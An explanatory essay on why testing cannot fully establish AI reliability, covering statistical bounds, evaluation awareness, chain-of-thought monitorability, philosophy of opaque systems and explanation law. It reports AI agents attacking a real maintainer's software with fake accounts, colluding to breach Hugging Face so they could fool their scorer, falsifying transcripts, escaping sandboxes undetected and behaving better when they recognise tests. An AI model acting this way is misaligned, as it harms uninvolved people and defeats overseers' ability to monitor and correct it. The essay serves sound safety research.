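If a model passes all n tests and n is large, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. A model that failed that often would fail about 30,000 times in 100 million uses.

The true failure rate could be much lower, or even zero, but 10,000 tests cannot show that. A single failure in those tests would raise the upper bound to about 4.7 in 10,000. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100 million, testers would need about 300 million tests without a failure.

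Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software such as aircraft flight controls, where the target may be less than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a program meets this target takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 342,000 years on one computer, or 342 years on a thousand.

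Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the falling rate of failures as programmers fix bugs, but this still takes far too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write the same program and run the versions side by side. If each of two versions fails on 1 run in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on only 1 run in 100 million. But the teams may make the same mistakes, and ruling that out by testing takes about as many runs as the shortcut was supposed to save. The Alignment Research Center hopes to get around the same obstacle with mechanistic estimates, which would use a network's structure to show whether its failures are independent.

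AI companies can run many copies of a model at once, which gives them an advantage over aircraft engineers. For short prompts, 300 million tests may be affordable. Deciding whether each output is a failure is harder. A computer can check a sum instantly, but an expert may need a long time to judge the transcript of an agent that worked for several days.

### When tests differ from use

The rule of three assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose 1% of a model's uses are long tasks with access to other software, and the model fails in 10% of those and never fails at anything else. In 100 million uses, it will fail 100,000 times. If the tests contain only short conversations, testers will find none of these failures, however many tests they run.

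Random tests are also a poor guide to what happens when people look for failures on purpose. A jailbreak might come up once in a billion ordinary prompts, but anyone who finds it can post it online, and thousands of people may use it the next day.

*Updates on AISI's work*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, reports that raising the usual limits on an agent's computation changes its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A test that allows little computation may therefore miss what a user with much more computing power can get the model to do.

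The rule also depends on the system staying the same. Developers retrain their models, rewrite the standing instructions that come before each conversation, connect new tools and adjust safety filters. After any of these changes, old results apply only if the change did not affect the behaviour that was tested, and nobody can be sure of that without a theory of the model. Conventional software has this problem too, but its engineers can often trace which parts of a program a change affects.

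Finally, the tests have to be independent of one another, and the system must not react to being tested. Flight control software behaves the same way in a laboratory as in the air, but some language models can distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently as a result.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability test measures what a model can do when someone is trying to get its best performance. One genuine success shows that the model has the ability. Failure is weaker evidence that the ability is absent, because the testers may have given poor instructions or too little computing time. The model may also have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

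A propensity test measures what a model tends to do, for example whether it sabotages a task when it has the chance. One bad action shows that the behaviour is possible, but how often it happens depends on the situation, and testers can try only some situations.

The two kinds of test can get mixed up in practice. *Updates on AISI's work* also reports that the institute found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. When a model passes such a test by cheating, the score may overstate its skill, and the cheating may reveal something about its tendencies.

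If a model cannot carry out a cyberattack, its users need not worry about whether it would try. This argument stops working as models improve, and developers then have to rely more on propensity tests, which are harder to trust. In April 2026, UK AISI reported on whether new Claude models would undermine AI safety research. It warned that good results did not show that the models would never do so in real conditions, because it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they detected that they were being tested.

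### When the model recognises the test

Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it can make the statistical bound much weaker. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Of 10,000 tests without a failure, only the 1,000 that it took for real use are evidence about real use. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000, which allows up to 300,000 failures in 100 million uses. If the model recognises every test, the results provide no bound. Testers don't know what share of tests a model recognises, so they don't know which bound applies.

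In Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model was often aware that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed this awareness by changing the model's internal activity, as described earlier, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

Auditors choose scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, so that 8% is not the rate to expect in ordinary use. The figure could also be too high or too low, because changing a model's activity can disturb it in other ways and may not have removed all of its awareness of being tested. Still, the result is strong evidence that the model scored 0% partly because it recognised the tests. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed this, since the model would presumably have recognised those too.

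### Replaying an attack

In July 2026, UK AISI tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

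In the worst run, the system submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the run from just before the attack (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). An agent on a long task cannot keep its whole history in context, so the surrounding software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The team edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation without internet access or asked it about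 the maintainer directly.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every run the team observed, even after 16 edits. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

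Five of the six other models in this experiment also attacked frequently in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would hurt real people. But when the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three of the models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. Even so, asking a model what would be wrong is evidently a poor substitute for observing what it does.

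The team also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how common the behaviour was. This table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside its task, and the main reason it wrote down in runs where it did not:

| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
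| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two scores of 0% have different weaknesses. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles, so it might attack if the attack were easier. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons, but the newer Claude models suspected far more often than Mythos 5 that they were being tested on whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

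The number of runs also limits the conclusion. A score of 0.3% suggests about 300 runs per model, for which the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1%. But those runs came from only 100 scenarios. If a model tends to do the same thing every time a scenario is repeated, 300 runs give little more information than 100 would, and the bound is closer to 3%.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. A model that thinks nothing around it is real may do things it would not do to real people, so Astra's 32% is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence when a model says it is in a simulation. This is sensible, since Mythos 5 also said that real people were simulated.

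### Reasoning that investigators can read

The last column of the table comes from the models' written reasoning. Without it, the two scores of 0% would have looked the same.

An agent's written reasoning is informative partly because a single pass through the network allows only a limited number of steps in sequence. If a plan is too complicated for one pass, some of it should appear in the text. A monitor, usually another language model, can then check the text for signs of trouble before the agent acts.

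This works only if the model needs to write down its reasoning and what it writes is a fair record. The replays give some reason to doubt that the record is fair. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real, they found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the answers. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, though human programmers who use such tools keep such files too.

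All the invalid arguments supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. Random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite view. The team calls this "motivated reasoning" and thinks the likely cause is training that favours completing tasks, although its evidence is only indirect. Preliminary checks of Mythos 5's chain of thought found similar arguments.

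Motivated reasoning makes monitoring harder because it can make a harmful action look innocent. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, for this reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the company's own separate incident with Mythos 5. In addition, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

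The team says it could not have understood the incident without the chain of thought. It adds that it is unclear how to verify this evidence, because it comes from the model under investigation.

### Why the reasoning is becoming less informative

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) reported tests in which leading models had little ability to shape their written reasoning on request. OpenAI was fairly optimistic about this result, since a model that cannot control its reasoning is less able to hide anything in it.

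By November, OpenAI had concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that make this reasoning less useful, though OpenAI calls them imperfect proxies. One is solving problems without writing anything down, which improved with some changes of architecture and as base models (language models before their further training as assistants) became better at predicting text. The other is controlling what the reasoning contains, which can increase with training on text written by other models and with reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results).

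This conclusion is troubling because most of the causes are ordinary ways of making models better. A developer who wanted to keep the reasoning informative might have to give up some of those improvements or find another way to monitor the model.

UK AISI has reported similar results. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how auditing, monitoring and incident investigation might become harder. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) explains that these results come from testing models before release.

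According to institute figures cited in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working, and these would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best earlier model solved problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still have difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures for how often models do it in normal use.

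Monitoring only an agent's actions does not fully replace reading its reasoning. In another test, models tried to escape simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded undetected, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of its runs overall. If refusals were equally common in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The tested version was a pre-release model with its safeguards off.

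According to 凤凰网科技, UK AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) suggests that models may be getting safer but harder to monitor. Both could be true, but much of the evidence that models are getting safer comes from what they do and write in tests. As that evidence gets weaker, the claim that they are safer becomes harder to support.

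### What the Hugging Face investigators had

The inquiry into the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how much investigators can learn from outputs alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices for the evaluation group METR. OpenAI gave the investigators roughly 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

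The breach began during a test of hacking ability. Many of the agents had received accidentally impossible tasks and started looking for ways to cheat. They were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

The investigators used the transcripts and messages to reconstruct most of these events, and found evidence in them about the agents' motives that the actions alone would not have provided. Wijk and colleagues concluded from what the agents wrote that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it. An outsider who saw only the break-in might reasonably have guessed that they wanted to steal answers. The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their tasks, and joined in partly to help their "peers".

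However, most of the transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, but all the cases the investigators found were obvious trials. More skilful falsification would be harder to notice, but Wijk and colleagues argue that if it had occurred, they would expect to have found some intermediate cases too, and they found none. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive.

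The agents made much less effort to alter their written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why. One possibility is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so the agents may never have learned to account for a scorer reading them. If so, the most useful evidence in the inquiry depended on a training choice that another developer might not make.

Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the attacking agents ran the same model. The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. Wijk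 and colleagues saw no case of an analysis agent lying to them, but are not confident that they would have noticed one.

Checking the transcripts was also expensive, at an estimated $400,000 or so in computing credits, roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, checking the 300 million clean tests needed to bound a failure rate at 1 in 100 million would cost about $90 billion. Most tests need far less scrutiny than a breach does, but the figure helps show why testers cannot simply run more long tasks.

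The episode also shows why a count of independent tests can mislead. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. A thousand tests of isolated agents might not have revealed this behavior, because what each agent did depended on the others.

The main model in the breach was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A company that tests only products it is about to launch would not have tested this model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model after the breach, so the investigators could not change one fact, run the model again and see whether it acted differently, as UK AISI did with Mythos 5. They lacked full black-box access to the model, let alone white-box access.

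The inquiry also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Both questions are among the most important, and transcripts alone would have been poor evidence on either.

### What testing is good for

Despite these weaknesses, tests remain the most productive source of evidence about large models. UK AISI discovered that Mythos 5 would attack a stranger's software project, and compared it with seven other models under the same conditions, without needing to understand a single neuron. Once developers can reliably reproduce a fault, they can also check whether a new version still has it.

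Tests are much better at showing that a fault exists than that it doesn't. One reproducible failure refutes the claim that a model never does something, regardless of whether the model treated the situation as a test or as real use. Testers who want to find faults therefore look for difficult cases instead of picking them at random, and usually find failures with far fewer tests. But if such a search finds nothing, the rule of three does not apply, because nobody knows how the cases they tried relate to ordinary use.

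White-box methods cannot replace behavioural tests, because researchers need those tests to check what the methods find. Researchers discovered that the apparent step in which Llama 3.1 8B carries a one was a false match only by disabling it and testing the model's addition. They likewise have to check a deception detector on cases where they know from other evidence that a model was deceiving someone. A detector that works only on the examples its designers had has the same problem as a behavioural test that does not resemble real use.

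Casper and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper on AI audits that auditors should combine tests with deeper access. An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate how a small change to an input would affect the output, which makes searching for failures much more efficient than trial and error. Because a model that fails a capability test may only need better prompting or a little practice, an auditor can also train it a little further to see whether an ability that seemed absent comes back quickly. Internal documents and training data can show auditors which faults to look for.

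Companies have reason to resist sharing model weights, which are valuable and could be stolen or leaked. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors do not need their own copy, because they could work at the company's offices or through an interface that lets them run white-box methods without downloading the model. The Hugging Face inquiry used the first arrangement for transcripts, and OpenAI kept the right to remove confidential information from the published report.

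Deeper access can reveal when a good result is misleading, though it does not remove the statistical limits. An auditor who could see only Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs might have noticed signs of test awareness, but could not have suppressed that awareness and measured how the model's behavior changed.

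## Whether it is reasonable to rely on what is not understood

People use language models for medical, legal and engineering work, although neither tests nor inspection can show how the models will behave in every situation. This kind of reliance is older than AI. Doctors have prescribed drugs without being able to explain how they worked, and physicists have used simulations that they could not understand in practice, as Schliesser (2026) notes in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*.

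### Opacity that effort can remove, and opacity it cannot

Much of the debate starts from a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009) calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person who does not know, at a given time, every element that matters for justifying the result. The process is "essentially" opaque if human limitations make it impossible for the person to know all of these elements.

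More work or disclosure can remove ordinary opacity. The network that adds modulo 113 was opaque until researchers worked out how it uses circles to add, and a company's secret formula stops being opaque once the company publishes it. Essential opacity remains no matter what anyone does. For example, a person checking one calculation per second without a break would need about 5,500 years to check the roughly 175 billion calculations behind a single token from an early version of ChatGPT.

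Whether it matters that some elements of a system are unknown depends on which elements are relevant. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) gives the example of a half-adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits. Someone who knows how it works can accept its result without tracing its signals every time. The arithmetic of a large model will always be too long for a person to check, but the model's mechanism may be opaque only because nobody has worked it out yet.

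Humphreys later described a different obstacle, "representational opacity". A neural network constructs its own internal representations, which may not translate into human concepts. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives the example of brain scans. A psychiatrist can explain to colleagues why they picked out a measurement such as the thickness of the cortex, but features that a network has constructed are hard to justify in the same way. Ratti still thinks Humphreys is too pessimistic, because scientists keep control over other important parts of the work.

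### Trust based on a record

Durán and Formanek think that people can be justified in trusting a process they cannot follow. They build on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed. Goldman compares a reliable source of beliefs to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from such a machine makes it likely that the next one will be good too, whereas a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

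1. A belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs.
2. A computer simulation can be such a process even if nobody can check all its steps.
3. Evidence from outside those steps can show that a particular simulation is reliable.
4. So people can be justified in believing its results without insight into the steps.

Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for the third premise. Researchers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match measurements, which engineers call verification and validation. They can compare models built in different ways. For example, two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, although one put the share of people infected 5% to 10% higher. Researchers can also consider how similar methods have performed before, and ask experts.

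Reliabilists usually do not require people to know that their methods are reliable, but Durán and Formanek require reasons for trusting a method. Those reasons depend on further methods, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends. Someone who understands a mechanism faces the same problem, because they have to trust the experiments that revealed it.

A bigger problem is that their theory was designed for simulations. Verification compares a program with the equations it is supposed to solve, and nobody has written equations that define a helpful reply. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and includes expert skill and research culture among the signs of reliability. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds public debate and stress-testing, which keep a system's reliability open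 to challenge. Although these practices can expose mistakes, they cannot supply the specification that verification needs.

### When the record stops applying

The main objection is that a system's good record supports relying on it only in conditions like those it has already met. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Engineers had reused software that worked well on Ariane 4, but the new rocket flew differently, and its horizontal velocity produced a number above 32,767, the largest the software's 16-bit format could hold. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses this case along with face recognition programs, which may misidentify people who wear surgical masks.

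The Ariane engineers could have found the limit by checking the code. Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that deep learning rarely allows such a check. Training can produce many networks that score equally well on tests but behave differently in use. Cases that are individually rare can also be common as a group, so even a large test set misses many of them. Because the networks are opaque, scientists can seldom tell in advance where one will fail. Duede concludes that a track record alone cannot justify relying on deep learning, but thinks other reasons can, and that these differ from scientists' reasons for trusting instruments or human experts.

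Humphreys also objected that one error can be bad enough to destroy trust even if it hardly changes the success rate. Durán takes this seriously and blames such errors on inadequate, incorrect or missing evidence of reliability. NarxCare, a program that monitors prescriptions, wrongly flagged a woman for drug misuse because her pets' medicines were listed under her name. Checking how the program assigns prescriptions to people could have revealed this fault even if its overall accuracy was high.

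Durán also suggests running a program again after a serious error. If the error recurs, it is probably systematic; otherwise it may have been bad luck, and people can go on trusting the program. This is poor advice for language models, whose output is usually partly random. A model that fails once in 1,000 runs will pass the second run 99.9% of the time, even though its failure rate is a stable property of the model.

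### Drugs that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London defended opaque systems in 2019 by comparing them with medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it relieves pain, and they still do not know why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies in the belief that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that this was false. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because the people taking them had more lung cancer and more deaths. London calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice" and concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation where causal knowledge is weak.

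Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane explained its main mechanism only in 1971. For much of that time, doctors relied on experience, because modern randomised trials began only in the 1940s. Lithium is a better example of relying on trials. John Cade reported its effect on mania in 1949, controlled trials followed, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1970.

The FDA can approve a drug whose mechanism is unknown, but the manufacturer must say so on the label, and controlled studies must provide substantial evidence that the drug works. The FDA also asks for animal studies of toxicity before human trials begin, and it collects reports of side effects after approval. So regulators have more evidence about an unexplained drug than a record of good results.

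The comparison between general-purpose AI models and drugs has limits, partly because some language models recognise tests and behave better in them, which a drug cannot do. Patients' expectations may affect the result of a drug trial, so researchers give some patients a placebo and conceal who received it. Evaluators have no equally dependable way to conceal a test from a model.

Doctors can also limit a dose. Lithium is poisonous at levels not far above the useful ones, so doctors monitor its concentration in the blood. In the 1940s, some Americans used lithium chloride in place of table salt with no one controlling the dose, and several died. A language model has no natural dose. A company can run thousands of copies for days, and the copies can affect people who never agreed to use them, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

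Human bodies change slowly, so an old drug trial usually remains informative, except when bacteria have evolved resistance to an antibiotic. AI systems and the conditions they are used in can change within months. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) discusses two such changes in medical AI. Patients may stop resembling those in the training data. Developers may also update the model, and doctors may then be unable to tell how or why its behaviour has changed.

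Regulators approve a drug for stated uses. Doctors may prescribe it for others, but the evidence behind the approval does not cover those. Nobody could list all the uses of a general-purpose chatbot, let alone run a trial for each.

London's own recommendations stay within most of these limits. He would restrict each system to specific tasks researchers have tested it on, compare it with standard care in trials, and keep checking it after deployment. A program that looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs could meet these conditions, but a chatbot that answers any medical question could meet them only for the kinds of question researchers had tested.

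Comparing accuracy is also difficult. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* points out that which of two decision-makers is more reliable can depend on the level of description. A program might be more accurate than doctors across all patients but less accurate for pregnant women, and a doctor with a pregnant patient would then need the comparison for pregnant women.

### The case for models that people can read

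The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should be made with models that are interpretable by design. She objects to the common alternative of using a black box and explaining its decisions afterwards with a simpler model. A simpler model that always agreed with the black box would make the black box unnecessary, and one that sometimes disagrees gives explanations that are sometimes wrong.

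Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. A list of three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predicts rearrest about as accurately. This is a strong argument against COMPAS. But COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps the formula secret, so the example does not show that three rules could replace a large neural network.

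In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a more readable model trained on the same data contained the rule that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to send asthma patients home would have put them in danger. The researchers decided not to use the neural network, because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that they could not see.

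In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model of this form:

risk score = f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

Each f is a separate curve that doctors can look at and correct, and the model also has terms for some pairs of factors. It predicted deaths about as well as the less readable methods the team compared it with.

London replies that the original prediction was correct about who dies under *current* treatment, which was all the data could show, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs treatment. London also warns that a readable model can lead people to mistake associations for causes. Both points are right, but researchers noticed the danger only because they could read one of the models. Further tests on past patients would have confirmed the asthma rule, since it was true of those patients. A trial in which doctors acted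 on the predictions might have exposed the problem, but it would have required sending people with asthma home.

Rudin argues that making a model interpretable does not generally make it less accurate. If many different models fit a dataset about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. This is most plausible for tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or blood pressure, and much less plausible for raw text, where a single word means little without its context.

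In recent work, legibility required far more compute in OpenAI's sparse language models but came with ordinary design improvements in Goodfire's image network. Caruana's curves, however, show doctors how the whole prediction adds up, which legible neurons do not. No language model close to the leading ones is interpretable in that sense, so for many tasks the interpretable models Rudin prefers do not yet exist.

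In medicine, the dispute is partly about how much authority a system has. Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2025 and found a compelling case against black-box algorithms that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks explanations.

### Human minds are opaque too

Patients rely on surgeons without knowing what happens in a surgeon's brain. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, adds that people do not fully know their own minds either. They cannot observe their neurons, they remember imperfectly, they do many things unconsciously, and they give explanations that serve their own purposes. Sarkar therefore doubts that anyone should expect a satisfactory explanation for every prediction of a very complex model, and notes that a theory can be useful even if it is wrong. Astronomers once predicted the planets' movements accurately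 by assuming that everything circled the Earth.

Societies have found other ways to manage the risks of relying on what people do not understand. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, agrees that relying on language models resembles relying on human experts, and describes how governments use audits and courts to deal with processes that no single person can follow. Licensing and liability serve a similar purpose for individual professionals.

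These institutions work partly because people are alike. An exam can test a small part of medicine because a person who passes it almost certainly has common sense and ordinary perception. A model may pass the same exam and still make a mistake no doctor would. Liability works because people fear losing their money or licence, but a model has neither, so the threat has to be aimed at its developer or user. People also share basic motives. When asked to test a company's security, Claude Mythos 5 attacked an unrelated person's software project to finish the job, which a human stranger given the same task would be unlikely to do.

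Unlike human experts, neural networks can also be copied. A second opinion can catch a doctor's mistake when doctors have different blind spots, but if both doctors rely on the same model, the second opinion may repeat the mistake.

In some respects, models are easier to study than people. London points out that researchers can measure and improve a program's accuracy more readily than a clinician's judgement. They can also rerun a model's decision with one fact changed, which they cannot do with a surgeon's.

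Schliesser worries mainly that opacity makes it harder to learn from disasters. Aircraft carry flight recorders to help investigators work out what went wrong, and Schliesser sees no equivalent for language models. Agents' transcripts partly fill this role, but an agent may falsify its own record. Developers could also borrow a rule from aviation for failures they cannot fully explain. According to the philosopher George Smith, who also investigated turbine failures, being unable to rule out a possible cause can be reason enough to guard against it.

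### When reliance is justified

How reliable a system has to be depends on who uses it and what could go wrong. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, give the example of a robot that helps police explore a suspected bomb laboratory. If its screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person but not for another. Most users cannot assess such a system themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt propose that independent experts certify it.

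| View | Reliance is justified if | What this means for a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Durán and Formanek | The system is usually right, and people have good reasons to think so | The evidence has to match the intended use |
| Schmidt and Blatt | The errors that remain, including the user's, are rare enough for the stakes | The same model may be acceptable for experts but not for novices |
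| London | Trials show that the system does a specific task at least as well as the alternatives | Each important use needs its own trial |
| Rudin | For high-stakes decisions, no interpretable model does as well | This rules out many risk scores, but fewer uses that involve free text |
| The comparison with human experts | Institutions can catch errors and hold someone responsible | Developers or users have to bear the liability |

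Opacity matters much less when people can check the result, as Duede also notes. A mathematician can accept a computer-checked proof without knowing how a model found it, and an engineer can test a bridge design with established equations. When an agent works for days on tasks whose results nobody can readily check, the user has to trust the process, and the evidence for trusting it is weakest in these cases.

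## What laws and company policies require

Laws and company policies cover some of the cases in which people have to trust systems they cannot check. They impose two kinds of duty: to explain a decision to the person it affects, such as someone refused a loan, and to show that a system is safe enough to release. An organization can meet either duty without meeting the other. For example, a company could test a model thoroughly and still be unable to explain any of its answers.

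| Rule | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU), Article 15 | Explain automated decisions to the people they affect | Applies since 2018 |
| AI Act (EU), Article 86 | Explain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems | Depends on rules due to apply in December 2027 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | Give reasons for refusing credit | Applies |
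| AI Act (EU), Article 55 | Test the most powerful general-purpose models and reduce their risks | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Executive order of June 2026 (US) | Give the government early access to top models | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Publish the company's assessment of its models' risks | Voluntary |

### A refused phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision with serious effects on them. In one case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The agency told CK only that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the score it sent her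 suggested that her credit was very good.

An Austrian court asked an expert what the agency had to disclose. The expert's list included the data about CK, the mathematical formula, and the value the agency had given her for each factor. Such a list suits a scorecard that adds up points, but a neural network has no separate value for each factor because the effect of one input depends on the others.

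In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A company cannot avoid the duty by saying that its system is complicated.

The Court therefore ruled out the weights and code as an explanation, and an exact translation into algebra or logic would fail for the same reason. It asked for something closer to a short mechanistic description of one decision. The words "actually applied" also require that description to be faithful to how the decision was made, so a plausible account is not enough.

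But the Court also suggested that the Austrian court could accept an easier kind of explanation, one that says how far different data about CK would have changed the result. An agency can work this out for any model by changing an input and running the model again, without knowing its internals. Rudin's objection to explaining a black box with a simpler model does not apply, because this explanation is exactly true of the model itself.

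An explanation of how one change would have altered the result is true only of that change. When both inputs to the XOR network are 0, the output is 0, and raising either input to 1 would change the output to 1. An applicant could correctly be told that raising either input would have helped, then raise both and get 0 again. Credit models probably seldom behave this way, but a list of single changes can leave out the principle that connects them. The Court did not decide whether such a list would be enough for a neural network.

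Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company must give the information it wants to protect to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. This solves the problem of secrecy, but a judge who received the weights of a large network would still need somebody to interpret them.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

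US lenders have had a similar duty since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to request them. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used, and saying only that the applicant's score was too low is not enough.

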